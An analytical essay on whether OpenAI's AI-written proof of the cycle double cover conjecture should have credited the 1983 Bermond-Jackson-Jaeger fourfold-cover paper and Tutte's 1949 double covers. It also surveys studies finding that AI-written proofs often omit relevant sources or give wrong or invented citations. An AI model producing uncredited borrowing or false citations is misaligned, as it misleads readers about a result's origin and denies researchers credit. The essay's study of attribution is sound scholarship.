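A supporting citation refers to a theorem that a proof needs in order to be valid. A credit citation refers to the work from which an idea or strategy came, whether or not the proof's validity depends on that work. OpenAI uses its ten references mostly for supporting citations and for the history of the problem:

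| Reference | What OpenAI cites it for | Does the proof need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kilpatrick (1975) | The 8-flow theorem | Yes, or Jaeger (1976) |
| Jaeger (1976) | The 8-flow theorem | Yes, or Kilpatrick (1975) |
| Jaeger (1985), a survey | Background, the planar case, the reduction to cubic graphs | Yes, for the reduction |
| Tutte (1954) | A translation between two forms of the 8-flow theorem | Only for the translation |
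| Seymour (1981) | The 6-flow theorem | No |
| Szekeres (1973) | Posing the conjecture, and the 3-edge-colourable case | No |
| Itai and Rodeh (1978) | Posing the conjecture | No |
| Seymour (1979) | Posing the conjecture | No |
| Tutte (1987), a letter | Posing the conjecture | No |
| Alspach, Goddyn and Zhang (1994) | The case of graphs that contain no version of the Petersen graph | No |

Tutte's 1954 theorem explains the name "8-flow". In a k-flow, every edge has a direction and a whole number from 1 to k − 1, and inflow equals outflow at every vertex. Tutte proved that a graph has a k-flow exactly when it has a nowhere-zero flow with labels from any given system of k elements that add and subtract in the usual way. There are eight binary triples, so a graph has a nowhere-zero flow over them exactly when it has an 8-flow, which uses the numbers 1 to 7. A proof that produces the triples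 directly, like the one Oum gives, doesn't need this translation. Kintali's version needs the translation because it starts from Seymour's 6-flow theorem, which supplies a flow with the numbers 1 to 5.

At most four of the ten references therefore support the proof. The other six concern history, partial results and a theorem that OpenAI describes as "unnecessary here", so a policy of citing only what the proof needs cannot explain why the 1983 paper is missing.

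OpenAI comes closest to explaining where its method came from in a remark about 3-edge-colourings. In a 3-edge-colourable cubic graph, all edges of one colour can have the same pair, as in the first cover of K4, so OpenAI describes its pairs as a relaxed form of a 3-edge-colouring. The remark shows how someone might have thought of the pairs, but OpenAI gives no reference for it.

### The 1983 paper

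A flow over the binary triples gives three even subgraphs, which cover some edges more often than others. Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger (1983), in *Shortest coverings of graphs with cycles*, made the coverage uniform by adding four more subgraphs. They proved that every bridgeless graph has seven even subgraphs that together cover each edge exactly four times.

Oum's short proof combines several even subgraphs by keeping the edges that lie in an odd number of them. The result is also an even subgraph, because the parity at each vertex does not change. The three subgraphs from the flow can be combined in four ways: first with second, first with third, second with third, and all three together.

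An edge labeled 100 lies only in the first subgraph. It therefore lies in every combination that includes the first subgraph, and there are three of these. An edge labeled 110 lies in the first and second subgraphs. It drops out when these two are combined with each other, and it drops out again when all three are combined, because it then occurs twice. It stays in the other two combinations. An edge labeled 111 drops out of all three pairs and stays only in the combination of all three subgraphs. The other labels behave in the same way, with the bits in a different order:

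| Label | Original subgraphs containing the edge | Combinations containing the edge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1, such as 100 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Two 1s, such as 110 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Three 1s, 111 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

With two bits, the same construction gives two original subgraphs and one combination. These form a double cover because every edge lies in exactly two of the three. An edge labeled 10 lies in the first subgraph and the combination, one labeled 01 in the second and the combination, and one labeled 11 in both original subgraphs.

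A cubic graph has a nowhere-zero flow with two-bit labels only if it is 3-edge-colourable, because the labels 10, 01 and 11 must all appear at each vertex. Adding a third bit makes the construction work for every bridgeless graph, but it then covers each edge four times instead of twice.

On some graphs, the fourfold cover can be halved to give a double cover. One example is K4 with the flow used earlier, whose only labels are 100, 010 and 110. The third bit is always 0, so the third subgraph is empty. The other six subgraphs are the three cycles of length four, each listed twice, so listing each once gives a double cover.

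In a cubic graph without a 3-edge-colouring, such as the Petersen graph, no selection from the seven even subgraphs covers every edge exactly twice. If one did, the remaining subgraphs would also cover every edge exactly twice, because all seven together cover each edge four times. One of the two groups would have at most three subgraphs, and a double cover by three or fewer even subgraphs gives a 3-edge-colouring. One could still break the subgraphs into single cycles and try to choose among those, but the construction gives no rule for doing so.

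DeVos's *Cycle double cover conjecture* (2007), a page on the website Open Problem Garden, lists the 1983 theorem next to a later one by Genghua Fan, who used Seymour's 6-flow theorem to cover every edge exactly six times. Combining copies of these two types of cover gives covers in which every edge occurs 8, 10, or any larger even number of times. Odd numbers are impossible for a cubic graph, because each even subgraph uses an even number of the edges at a vertex, and covering three edges an odd number of times each would require an odd total. Before July 2026, two was therefore the only possible number still in doubt.

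The 1983 theorem and OpenAI's proof share a starting point and a general plan, which is to turn the flow into even subgraphs that cover every edge equally often. Jaeger and his co-authors had thus already used this plan on all bridgeless graphs, including those for which the double cover conjecture was difficult.

The 1983 construction and OpenAI's proof differ in how they decide which subgraphs contain an edge. In the 1983 construction, the edge's label alone determines this. In OpenAI's proof, the pair on an edge also depends on choices that have to agree across the whole graph. The 1983 construction has no such choices to coordinate, so it has no system of equations and no counterpart to OpenAI's proof that the system always has a solution.

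### What mathematicians usually cite it for

The title of the 1983 paper refers to the related problem of covering every edge at least once with cycles whose total length is as small as possible. Total length is the number of edges in the cycles, counting repetitions. Fourfold covers help with this problem. If a graph has m edges, the seven subgraphs contain 4m edges in total, or 4m/7 on average. Any three different subgraphs cover the whole graph if none is the combination of the other two. Averaging over all such choices shows that some three have a total length of at most 12m/7, or about 1.71m.

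Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger proved a slightly better bound of 5m/3, or about 1.67m. *Bound on shortest cycle covers* (2024) records that Noga Alon and Michael Tarsi proved it independently. Alon, who commented on OpenAI's proof in Scientific American, conjectured with Tarsi that a length of 7m/5 is always enough. For the Petersen graph, which has 15 edges, the proved bound is 25 and the conjectured one is 21.

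Ury Jamshy and Tarsi proved that the 7m/5 conjecture, which is about short covers, implies the cycle double cover conjecture. The implication runs only in that direction, so OpenAI's theorem does not settle the 7m/5 conjecture.

In *Short Cycle Covers of Cubic Graphs*, Král’, Nejedlý and Šámal cite the 1983 paper for the 5m/3 bound, which they improve to 34m/21 (about 1.62m) for bridgeless cubic graphs. A search for work on short covers would lead to the 1983 paper quickly. Someone looking only for attempts to prove the double cover conjecture might take longer to see why it matters, because its title does not mention double covers or flows.

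The paper was not obscure, however. The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, lists 67 works that cite Bermond and colleagues, including the 1994 paper by Alspach, Goddyn and Zhang, which is among OpenAI's ten references. The Open Problem Garden page on the conjecture also lists the 1983 paper and explains in one sentence that its theorem comes from the 8-flow theorem. The connection Bloom pointed out was therefore on a public page almost twenty years before OpenAI's proof.

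### Tutte's double covers

Hušek and Šámal trace the technique of turning flows into double covers to Tutte's 1949 paper, *On the imbedding of linear graphs in surfaces*. Zhang describes two theorems from that paper in a historical note from September 2026. Both concern double covers whose cycles have directions. A double cover is orientable if its cycles can be directed so that the two passing through any edge run along it in opposite directions.

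Tutte's first theorem is that a cubic graph has an orientable double cover by three even subgraphs exactly when it is bipartite. A graph is bipartite if its vertices can be split into two groups so that every edge joins one group to the other. The cube is an example, and the borders of its three pairs of opposite faces give the three even subgraphs. This cover is orientable because, if every border is directed anticlockwise as seen from outside the cube, the borders of neighbouring faces run along their shared edge in opposite directions.

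The second theorem is that a cubic graph has an orientable double cover by four even subgraphs exactly when it is 3-edge-colourable. K4 contains triangles, so it is not bipartite, but it is 3-edge-colourable. Its four triangles are the faces of a tetrahedron, and they form an orientable double cover when each is directed clockwise as seen from outside.

This second theorem contains the 3-edge-colourable case of the conjecture and came 24 years before the 1973 paper by George Szekeres that OpenAI credits for that case. OpenAI's sentence is not false, because Szekeres did make the observation, but a reader would naturally assume he was the first to make it. Hušek and Šámal also write that the result "goes back to Szekeres", in the same paper that traces the broader technique to Tutte. DeVos had credited Tutte in 2007 with a version stated in terms of flows, that every graph with a nowhere-zero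 4-flow has a double cover. A cubic graph has such a flow exactly when it is 3-edge-colourable.

To connect Tutte's result with the new proof, Hušek and Šámal write both as systems of equations. For a 3-edge-colourable cubic graph, the labels f(e) can be the two-bit strings 10, 01 and 11, one for each colour. At every vertex, one can also put the three edges in the order of their colours. Each edge e with ends u and v then satisfies

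t_u + t_v + ε_e f(e) = 00,

where t_u and t_v are the strings chosen at the two ends and ε_e is a bit. Setting all the unknowns to zero solves every equation at once. Other solutions give other covers. K4 has eight solutions in total, which give just two different lists of cycles: the three cycles of length four and the four triangles. Each list occurs four times because adding the same string to every t_v only renames the subgraphs.

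Without a 3-edge-colouring, the labels need a third bit, and there are no colours to order the edges consistently. OpenAI allows any order and puts the resulting mismatch, d_e, on the right-hand side of the equation instead of zero.

Hušek and Šámal call this added right-hand side "the key novelty" of OpenAI's approach. If some d_e is not 000, setting the unknowns to zero no longer works, and it is not clear in advance that any solution exists. They describe this question of solvability as the hard part. The new idea therefore includes both allowing these right-hand sides and the argument that they never contradict one another.

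Their description also fits Bloom's guess about why people missed the proof. Someone who knew Tutte's case might expect to find labels that match without correction, and give up after finding that some graphs have no suitable colouring. This makes Bloom's explanation more specific, but it is not evidence that anyone tried the method and abandoned it.

### Which ideas were new

Several mathematicians rewrote the proof without identifying the 1983 paper as a precursor. Oum cites that paper only for the fourfold cover, in a closing section on related conjectures. Geelen cites only two papers, OpenAI's and a 1979 paper by Jaeger that contains the 8-flow theorem. Carmesin does not mention the 1983 paper, and neither do Hušek and Šámal.

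Kintali's survey of earlier work omits it but names other research connecting flows with double covers. Cun-Quan Zhang, who also wrote the 2026 note on Tutte, had studied how flows with the numbers 1 to 3 lead to double covers with a bounded number of cycles. Dezheng Xie and Zhang had obtained double covers from suitable pairs of flows, under extra conditions on the edges and their labels. The strategy belonged to an established line of research, and citing the 1983 paper alone would not have covered all of it.

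Some of the other authors' omissions count more strongly against Bloom than others. Geelen wrote the note to clarify the argument and included almost no history, so its short reference list is weak evidence of where the ideas came from. Hušek and Šámal explicitly discuss the origin of the technique and trace it to Tutte. Šámal also knew the 1983 paper, since he and his co-authors had cited it in their work on short covers. Hušek and Šámal's choice of Tutte is therefore better evidence that the 1983 paper is not the closest precursor of the final step.

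It does not follow that Bloom chose the wrong paper. Tutte's method gives double covers but only for 3-edge-colourable cubic graphs. The 1983 method works for every bridgeless graph but covers each edge four times. OpenAI's proof combines the double cover of the first with the generality of the second, so both papers contain part of its strategy:

| Idea | Earliest source discussed here | Treatment in the OpenAI paper |
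|---|---|---|
| Every bridgeless graph has a nowhere-zero flow over the binary triples | Kilpatrick (1975) and Jaeger (1976) | Cited |
| A 3-edge-colouring gives a double cover | Tutte (1949) | Credited to Szekeres (1973) |
| A flow with two-bit labels gives a double cover | Tutte (1949) | Not cited |
| A flow over the binary triples gives an even cover of any bridgeless graph | Bermond and colleagues (1983) | Not cited |
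| Mismatched pairs lead to equations with a right-hand side | OpenAI (2026) | New |
| Those equations always have a solution for three-bit labels | OpenAI (2026) | New |

Here an "even cover" means one in which all edges occur equally often, four times in the 1983 theorem.

Bloom's first premise is right about the strategy, but whether it is right overall depends on what counts as the "core mathematical ideas", a phrase from The Decoder's paraphrase of his thread. The plan of turning a flow over binary triples into a cover goes back at least to 1983. But the 1983 paper does not contain the method of making every edge occur exactly twice, and Tutte's paper contains that method only for graphs where the labels can be made to match from the start.

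Bloom's second premise holds for both papers, since OpenAI cites neither the 1983 paper nor Tutte's 1949 paper. It refers readers to Jaeger's 1985 survey for further background but does not say that earlier mathematicians had already built covers from flows.

### The letter about the conjecture's origin

OpenAI credits Tutte, Itai and Rodeh, Szekeres, and Seymour, in that order, with posing the conjecture. For Tutte, it cites a personal letter to the Austrian graph theorist Herbert Fleischner, dated 22 July 1987. Zhang printed the full letter in the September note, and the letter does not support the claim as OpenAI states it.

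Fleischner had evidently asked where the conjecture came from. Tutte replied that he too had been "puzzled to find an original reference". He thought mathematicians had discussed the conjecture long before anyone published it, and wrote, "I don't remember referring to the conjecture in my own writings." The closest result he recalled proving was that bipartite cubic graphs and other 3-edge-colourable cubic graphs have double covers. He named the paper containing that proof and dated it to 1948, though Hušek and Šámal, and also Zhang, date it to 1949.

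Tutte's letter shows that he worked on the problem early, but he does not say in it that he posed the conjecture. DeVos and Oum are more cautious and attribute the conjecture to Szekeres and Seymour, who formulated it independently in the 1970s. Oum adds that Itai and Rodeh stated an equivalent version. Carmesin, writing after OpenAI's announcement, lists the same four names as OpenAI, in the same order.

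Zhang concludes from the letter that the problem is at least 80 years old, and objects to news reports that called it 50 years old. The letter is evidence that the problem predates the publications of the 1970s. An age of at least 80 years is plausible, but the letter does not establish it, because Tutte gives no date for the early conversations and his own paper takes the problem back only 77 or 78 years.

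Wikipedia's article on the conjecture has the same four attributions in the same order as OpenAI's paper, and cites the same letter. The order is neither alphabetical nor chronological by the publications cited, which suggests a connection between the two lists. OpenAI's document also links to Wikipedia's article on bridges. Both texts could have followed an older source, so this doesn't prove that the model copied the list from Wikipedia.

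OpenAI's reference to the letter probably came from another work as well. The letter was private, and the reference gives only the correspondents and the date. Fleischner showed Zhang the original in his Vienna office sometime before 2010 and gave him a photocopy, which Zhang said he would cite in his next book. Whoever or whatever wrote OpenAI's reference could have known about the letter without reading it. The letter gives the title of Tutte's early paper, but OpenAI's list doesn't include that paper.

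## Whether the model took the idea from the literature

According to The Decoder, Bloom assumed that the 1983 paper and related work were "a big influence" on OpenAI's proof, because such models usually begin by reading the related papers. But a model can also arrive at an old strategy without reading the paper that introduced it, and OpenAI has published too little about the run to show which happened here. The evidence is much better for Bloom's more general claim that AI-written proofs often use ideas from the literature without citing them.

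### Four routes to an old idea

A model can look up an idea while it works on a problem. A log of its searches and the pages it opened would show whether it did.

The model can also recall the idea from training. Language models can reproduce parts of their training text without any search, usually with no record of the source. If a proof shares unusual notation, wording or mistakes with an older paper, and the log contains no search for that paper, recall is the likely explanation. If the model can correctly state what the older paper proves with its search tool switched off, it could have recalled the idea, but this does not show that it did so in a particular run. The decisive test would be to train a second model on the same text without the paper or anything derived from it, but that is far too expensive for a dispute about a citation.

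The model may instead have rebuilt the idea from standard tools, as a mathematician might who knows the textbook theorems but not the paper. Its working notes would show this if they recorded the model developing the idea step by step, including failed attempts. A short, natural path from well-known theorems to the idea makes rebuilding plausible but does not prove it.

Finally, the model may have no link to the earlier work, meaning that neither the work nor anything derived from it was in the training text, the search results or the instructions. This is almost impossible to establish for an idea that has been in print for decades. Researchers can come closer to establishing it with unpublished mathematics. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared in print or online. Even then,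 the ideas used in a solution may be in the literature.

### What is known about OpenAI's run

OpenAI's prompt allowed public search "only for ordinary mathematical background or standard named theorems", and not for a solution to "this exact conjecture". This weakens Bloom's inference, because the model was not free to follow its usual habit. But an agent could still have read the 1983 paper without breaking the rule, since the paper does not solve the conjecture and could have come up in a search for the 8-flow theorem. Spencer describes the rule as a ban on searching for existing solution attempts, which is stricter than its wording.

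The prompt also gave the model some direction. Its list of approaches to explore includes "flow formulations" and "algebraic viewpoints", and the proof uses algebra to solve a flow formulation. This is a weak hint, since the list is broad enough to include most ways of attacking the problem. More specifically, the prompt says that "constructions of cycle covers with some edges covered other than twice" would not count as a solution, and the fourfold cover from 1983 is such a construction. Whoever wrote the prompt probably knew of such covers, so some knowledge of this line of research may have reached the model through the prompt.

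The prompt contains no instruction to report the source of an idea, so an agent that had used the 1983 paper would not have been told to say so. Some agents were assigned to attack every candidate proof and given a list of errors to look for, such as closed walks mistaken for cycles and reductions that introduce bridges, but the list does not include missing attribution.

The write-up was a separate job, which OpenAI attributes to Codex. The published prompt covers only the search for a proof, so we don't know what material or instructions Codex received. It may have had the agents' notes and dropped a reference, or it may have had only the finished proof and looked for references afterwards. The reference list is therefore weak evidence of what the agents read. It does include precise details, such as a proposition number and two section numbers from Jaeger's 1985 survey and a page number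 from Szekeres's paper. These suggest that the survey, or a detailed description of it, was available at some point, but we can't tell when.

According to Spencer's list, OpenAI released the proof, the prompt and the Lean code. None of these shows what the agents searched for, read or tried. The prompt included an instruction for the model to keep "an explicit registry of approach families", grouped by mathematical idea, so the run should have produced a useful record. If OpenAI still has that registry, it might show when the flow approach appeared and what that approach started from.

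Without such a record, it remains possible but unproven that the model looked the idea up. The model probably recalled it, at least in a general form, since dozens of later works and a public web page refer to the 1983 paper and it would be surprising if none of them had been in the training text. But the model could have seen the idea in training without using it in the proof.

It is also plausible that the model rebuilt the idea itself. Oum's version of the proof needs only two outside theorems and some elementary linear algebra. OpenAI's comparison of its pairs with a 3-edge-colouring also suggests a way to reach the proof without fourfold covers, though Codex may have added the comparison after the proof was finished. Scientific American reported that the proof "just followed and combined methods humans had tried before", but that would be true whether the model had looked those methods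 up, recalled them or rebuilt them.

The proof starts from the 8-flow theorem and cites it, so we can rule out only that the model had no link to earlier research. Bloom is right that the literature influenced the proof in a broad sense, but his stronger assumption that the 1983 paper and related works were a big influence is still a guess. It seems most likely that the model recalled some of the argument and rebuilt the rest, since the general plan was widely available but the final step was not available anywhere.

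One easy test would be to run the published prompt again with search turned off. If the model found the same strategy, that would show it could have produced the proof without searching, but not whether it remembered the strategy from its training data or worked it out again.

### How often AI-written proofs omit their sources

*First Proof Second Batch*, which appeared a month before OpenAI's proof, gives the most relevant measurement of how often this happens. Abouzaid and colleagues tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic teams' systems, which call public models repeatedly and check their output. The four systems produced 39 solutions to ten problems. At least two expert referees read each solution, mainly for correctness, and also commented on its citations.

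The referees flagged 15 of the 39 solutions, or 38 per cent, for failing to cite relevant work. They flagged 12 for citations that were wrong or invented, or that did not support the claim. Four solutions had both faults, so 23 had at least one.

The clearest borrowing was in a problem that Richard Schwartz of Brown University had adapted from his own published theorem about paper Möbius bands. Three systems solved it, all by translating his published proof to the new setting. One followed his paper line by line in places, using its terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and its labels B, T, D and H, but did not cite it. Another used the same labels and cited two older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's. The third cited Schwartz only as background for the second half of its argument, although the first half followed his work closely. The tally lists this third solution under incorrect citations,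 so the figure of 15 probably understates uncredited borrowing.

Shared labels are strong evidence that a paper's text influenced a solution, through search or training. Bloom's quoted remarks include no comparable evidence for the cycle double cover proof. They refer to shared ideas, and two authors are much more likely to have the same idea independently than to choose the same four letters.

A referee of a different problem, in computability theory, reasoned much as Bloom did, inferring influence from a similarity and from how easily the systems could have found the source. Two solutions resembled a technique by the mathematician Turetsky but did not mention it. The referee thought it "reasonably likely" that the systems had known of this work, partly because the problem shared keywords with the title of Turetsky's paper. In this case, however, First Proof published the systems' logs,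 so others can look for evidence of a search.

These results support Bloom's claim that the problem is frequent, but the 38 per cent is not a general rate for AI-written proofs. It depends on the choice of problems, one of which was a deliberate variation on a published theorem. It also includes solutions that failed, and the systems used older models than GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure does not show that AI systems are worse at this than people, because we do not know how often referees would flag human authors under the same conditions.

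A model can omit relevant work even when asked to cite carefully. The prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro asked for careful citations for intermediate statements and the usual standards of mathematical scholarship, but the referees still found relevant work missing from four of its ten solutions. A model that cites more can also produce more false citations. *QED* (2026), which presents a system for generating proofs, reports that a high percentage of the citations in research-level proofs by strong models contained errors when no separate program checked them.

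### Solutions that were already in print

Sometimes a model produces an entire solution that someone has already published. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for the danger that an AI system reproduces knowledge from its training without acknowledging the source. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent based on Gemini, on the 700 problems then listed as open on Bloom's site.

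Aletheia's own checker passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of them. They found 137 to be wrong and 63 to be technically correct, but 50 of the correct answers solved a misreading of the problem, often a trivial one. The remaining 13 answered the question Erdős had intended:

| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
| Aletheia found a published solution | 5 |
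| Aletheia produced a solution, and people later found one in print | 3 |
| Aletheia solved part of a problem, apparently for the first time | 3 |
| Aletheia solved the whole problem, apparently for the first time | 2 |

Three of the eight solutions that Aletheia produced itself were not new. Feng and colleagues scanned the logs of the model's reasoning for these three and concluded that it had not taken them directly from the published solutions. They could not rule out that the model had absorbed them in training or through some intermediate source. OpenAI's logs would probably have the same limitation. They could show whether an agent opened the 1983 paper, but even if none did, the model might still have recalled the idea.

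Searching the literature took longer than any other part of the project. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as the team and outside experts found earlier work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a survey from November, puts it at four. One answer turned out to be an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had settled a question of Erdős. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which covers AI-generated proofs in a branch of analysis, warns that an earlier result may also be hard to find because it uses different terminology or is part of a more general theorem. Formal verification in Lean does not check whether a proof is new.

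The Gemini study concerns proofs, but it counted complete solutions that were already in print, which is a different problem from the one Bloom described. Nobody had published a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. Feng and colleagues also concluded that their problems had stayed open because they were obscure, whereas the cycle double cover conjecture was famous and specialists had worked on it for decades.

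Kevin Barreto, one of the study's authors, made a remark closer to Bloom's complaint. He had helped obtain solutions to several Erdős problems from GPT-5.2 Pro, and stressed that they closely followed earlier human arguments. Three of the solutions appear to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. In these cases an old method gave seemingly new results, as Bloom says of OpenAI's proof.

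### Experts who looked for borrowing

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that each of 50 AI-written research documents contained plagiarism and to search for the source. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches earlier work point by point). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier works without credit.

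The experts gave 18 documents, or 36 per cent, a score of 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed the score for 12 documents, or 24 per cent. Gupta and Pruthi could not reach every author.

These percentages are weak evidence about proofs. The documents were machine learning proposals and papers, mostly on language technology, and 36 of the 50 came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The procedure for generating those 36 began by retrieving related papers, so the model always had sources available. A research proposal can also consist entirely of someone else's method, whereas a correct proof of an open conjecture must contain at least one step that nobody had managed before.

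The study does apply to OpenAI's proof in one respect, because whether readers find borrowing depends heavily on whether they are looking for it. In an earlier study, experts who had not been told to look for borrowing rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi included four sample proposals from that study in their own, and two received a confirmed score of 4 or 5. Automatic checks did not replace suspicious readers, since the procedure's own similarity filter removed only about 1 per cent of proposals and passed some that later received a 5. The mathematicians who rewrote OpenAI's proof were likewise concerned with whether it was correct and how to explain it, and most of them did not mention the 1983 paper either.

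### Two teams with the same model

In July 2026, two teams that had both used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra submitted nearly the same result in quantum cryptography on the same day. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reported that the submissions were three hours and 18 minutes apart. One was by Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and the other by Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, professors at two campuses of the University of California. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the same open question in a talk earlier that month.

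The question concerned unclonable encryption, which uses quantum states to protect a message from being split. An attacker who intercepts the encrypted message should not be able to divide it between two people so that both can read it once they learn the key. If the message is a single bit, the two can always succeed half the time by agreeing on a guess. Both teams proved that, with n quantum bits, no attack succeeds with a probability above

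1/2 + 1/2 · √(2^n / (4^n − 1)).

For n = 20, this is about 50.05 per cent.

Ragavan (2026), in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, calls Ananth and Sahai's construction and proof "essentially identical", apart from the presentation and the proof of one lemma. Yet the two teams used the model differently. Ragavan checked its progress every two hours and pushed it towards simpler methods after its first attempts gave only weak bounds. The model found the full proof in the sixth round. Ananth and Sahai used a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, that helps models pursue and criticise possible solutions.

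The teams later merged their papers into *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026), which describes their original conversations with the model as "concurrent and independent". This is accurate in that neither team had seen the other's work, but both started with the same question, published literature and model. The paper also says that the teams' instructions to the model drew partly on OpenAI's cycle double cover prompt, which it cites.

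The literature explains part of the agreement. Shortly before posting, Ananth remembered seeing the model's first proposed scheme somewhere. Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and several collaborators had published essentially the same construction earlier that year. Their version allowed only a restricted set of keys, too small for the strong security the two teams proved. The final scheme allows all 4^n − 1 keys of the relevant type. At the same time, a third group, including one of Broadbent's collaborators, was studying a family of schemes that contains this one. Extending the earlier scheme may therefore have been a fairly natural step for anyone who knew the field, even without this model.

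The sociologist Robert Merton called discoveries that several people make separately "multiples". They normally suggest that existing knowledge had brought a result within reach. Two runs of one model are weaker evidence of this than two people working separately, because both runs come from the same system. They do show that the model can find the proof under different kinds of guidance. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) predicted that computerised proof would make simultaneous discovery rarer, because large coordinated groups would do the work. Here a widely available model had the opposite effect, by letting small teams work on the same question within days of hearing it.

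A second run of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on the cycle double cover conjecture would be weak evidence for the same reason. If it produced the same proof, we would learn that the model finds the flow strategy reliably, but both runs would have started from the same training. Even models from different companies can share a source. Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia and GPT-5.2 Pro separately found the same counterexample to Erdős Problem 397. The problem later turned out to be a variant of one from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

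## What the paper owed its sources, and who owed it

OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to tell whether its model took the strategy from the 1983 paper. Either way, mathematicians expect authors to credit a known precursor, so OpenAI should have mentioned the earlier covers built from flows. The omission is a minor fault, not plagiarism. The company was responsible for the citations because a model cannot be held accountable for a paper.

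### What each kind of citation is for

A supporting citation lets readers check a step that a proof leaves out. For example, OpenAI cites Proposition 4 of Jaeger's 1985 survey instead of proving that it is enough to consider cubic graphs. Without that reference, the proof would have a gap.

A credit citation doesn't affect whether a proof is valid. In its ethical guidelines, last revised in 2022, the American Mathematical Society (2005) calls correct attribution "essential" because it benefits people whose careers may depend on recognition, and because it records when, where and sometimes how original ideas entered mathematics. Bachman explains the first reason in *The Leiden Declaration*. A mathematician may spend years on one theorem and get nothing directly from it except a line on a CV. Invitations, grants and promotions come later and depend on credit, often in the form of citations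 by others. For a paper that is 43 years old, the historical reason probably matters more.

Credit citations also lead readers to related problems. On the Open Problem Garden page that names the 1983 theorem, DeVos takes every cycle in the fourfold cover once in each direction, so the cycles traverse every edge four times each way. The page then gives the conjecture that some list of cycles traverses every edge exactly twice each way, which was open in 2007. Applying the same doubling to the double cover from OpenAI's theorem now proves it. Someone who read only the OpenAI paper would have no reason to notice this.

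### What the professional codes ask for

In its guidelines, the American Mathematical Society expects mathematicians to know the work related to their research and to give "appropriate credit", even to unpublished material. It adds that a "claim of independence may not be based on ignorance of widely disseminated results." The guidelines also apply to institutions that employ mathematicians or publish mathematics, which would include OpenAI. The society cannot enforce them and says they are not rigid rules.

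The European Mathematical Society's *Code of Practice for Mathematical Publication* (2025) similarly says that authors should carefully try to find out whether their results are new, include all appropriate attributions, and correct any omissions promptly. Both societies leave authors to judge what is "appropriate", so neither text settles whether this paper needed this reference.

Both treat plagiarism as a separate and more serious matter. The American society describes it as the "knowing presentation" of someone else's discovery as one's own. The European society's ethics committee writes in its *Comments on the EMS Code of Practice for Mathematical Publication* (2017) that plagiarism in mathematics normally requires a deliberate act. The American Mathematical Society's *Authorial Integrity Policy* quotes a broader definition, which the US National Science Foundation uses for research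 proposals. That definition covers the appropriation of ideas without appropriate credit and does not mention intent.

There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI deliberately hid the 1983 paper, and Bloom's quoted remarks do not include the word "plagiarism". The omission can still be a fault. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS Handbook* lists "inadequate citations" as an example of unethical behaviour separate from plagiarism, though "unethical" is a harsh label for one missing sentence.

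The American guidelines do not mention AI, but more recent texts do. Under the European code, authors must acknowledge their use of AI tools and take full responsibility for the content. The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy for its journals, warns that AI tools may reproduce published material. It tells authors to reference "any supporting work on which the created output depends".

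The most relevant text is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which appeared on 2 June, five weeks before OpenAI's proof. In it, a working group of 16 researchers, including Alper, Barany and Chavarri Villarello, argues that because automated tools are known to be bad at attribution, people who use them have an extra duty to make a "proactive effort" to find and credit the sources that made a result possible. If they cannot do so satisfactorily, they should say so in the publication. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration.

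The declaration does not bind OpenAI. Under it, collaborations between mathematicians and industry should meet the same standards as other mathematicians, and a company could argue that an in-house project is not such a collaboration. But the reason for the extra duty applies equally to a company working alone.

### Defences of the reference list

OpenAI cited every older theorem about graphs that its proof needs, which makes the proof possible to check. OpenAI could offer this as a defense, and it might even satisfy the London Mathematical Society's rule, if "depends" refers only to logical dependence. But citing only what a proof needs does not serve the historical purpose of attribution, and OpenAI did not limit itself to necessary references anyway.

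Another possible defence is that turning flows into covers is common knowledge among graph theorists. The European Mathematical Society's committee accepts that many results are "widely known" and that attributing standard results in detail is not always possible or desirable. This defence is reasonable for the general idea of getting even subgraphs from a flow, which specialists use without thinking about its origin.

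It works less well for the 1983 theorem, which is still known by its authors' names. Another page on Open Problem Garden calls it "Bermond, Jackson, and Jaeger's (7,4)-cycle-cover theorem", because it uses seven even subgraphs to cover each edge four times. OpenAI also gave sources for simpler facts, crediting Jaeger with the observation that the borders of a planar graph's regions provide a double cover, and Szekeres with the one-line argument for 3-edge-colourable cubic graphs. If those facts needed sources, so did a theorem about all bridgeless graphs.

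The paper's short length is a poor excuse for the missing citations. A three-page note does not need a history of the subject, but DeVos explained the connection between the 8-flow theorem and the fourfold cover in one sentence. OpenAI included a parenthesis about Seymour's 6-flow theorem, which the proof does not use, and could have added a sentence such as "Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger used the same kind of flow to cover every edge four times." OpenAI published the paper on its own website, so it had no journal page limit to meet.

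OpenAI's paper refers readers to Jaeger's survey "for further background". Jaeger had good reason to discuss the 1983 paper there, since he had co-written it only two years before the survey appeared. But OpenAI gave section numbers when it wanted to credit Jaeger with something specific, and readers would not learn from a general reference to a twelve-page survey that the strategy of this proof has a precedent.

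Finally, OpenAI could say that the model rediscovered the idea independently. If true, this fully answers a charge of plagiarism, but not the complaint about credit, because authors are supposed to look for related work even when their ideas are independent. This defence also conflicts with the one about common knowledge, because the more widely known the strategy was, the less an author can rely on not having known about it.

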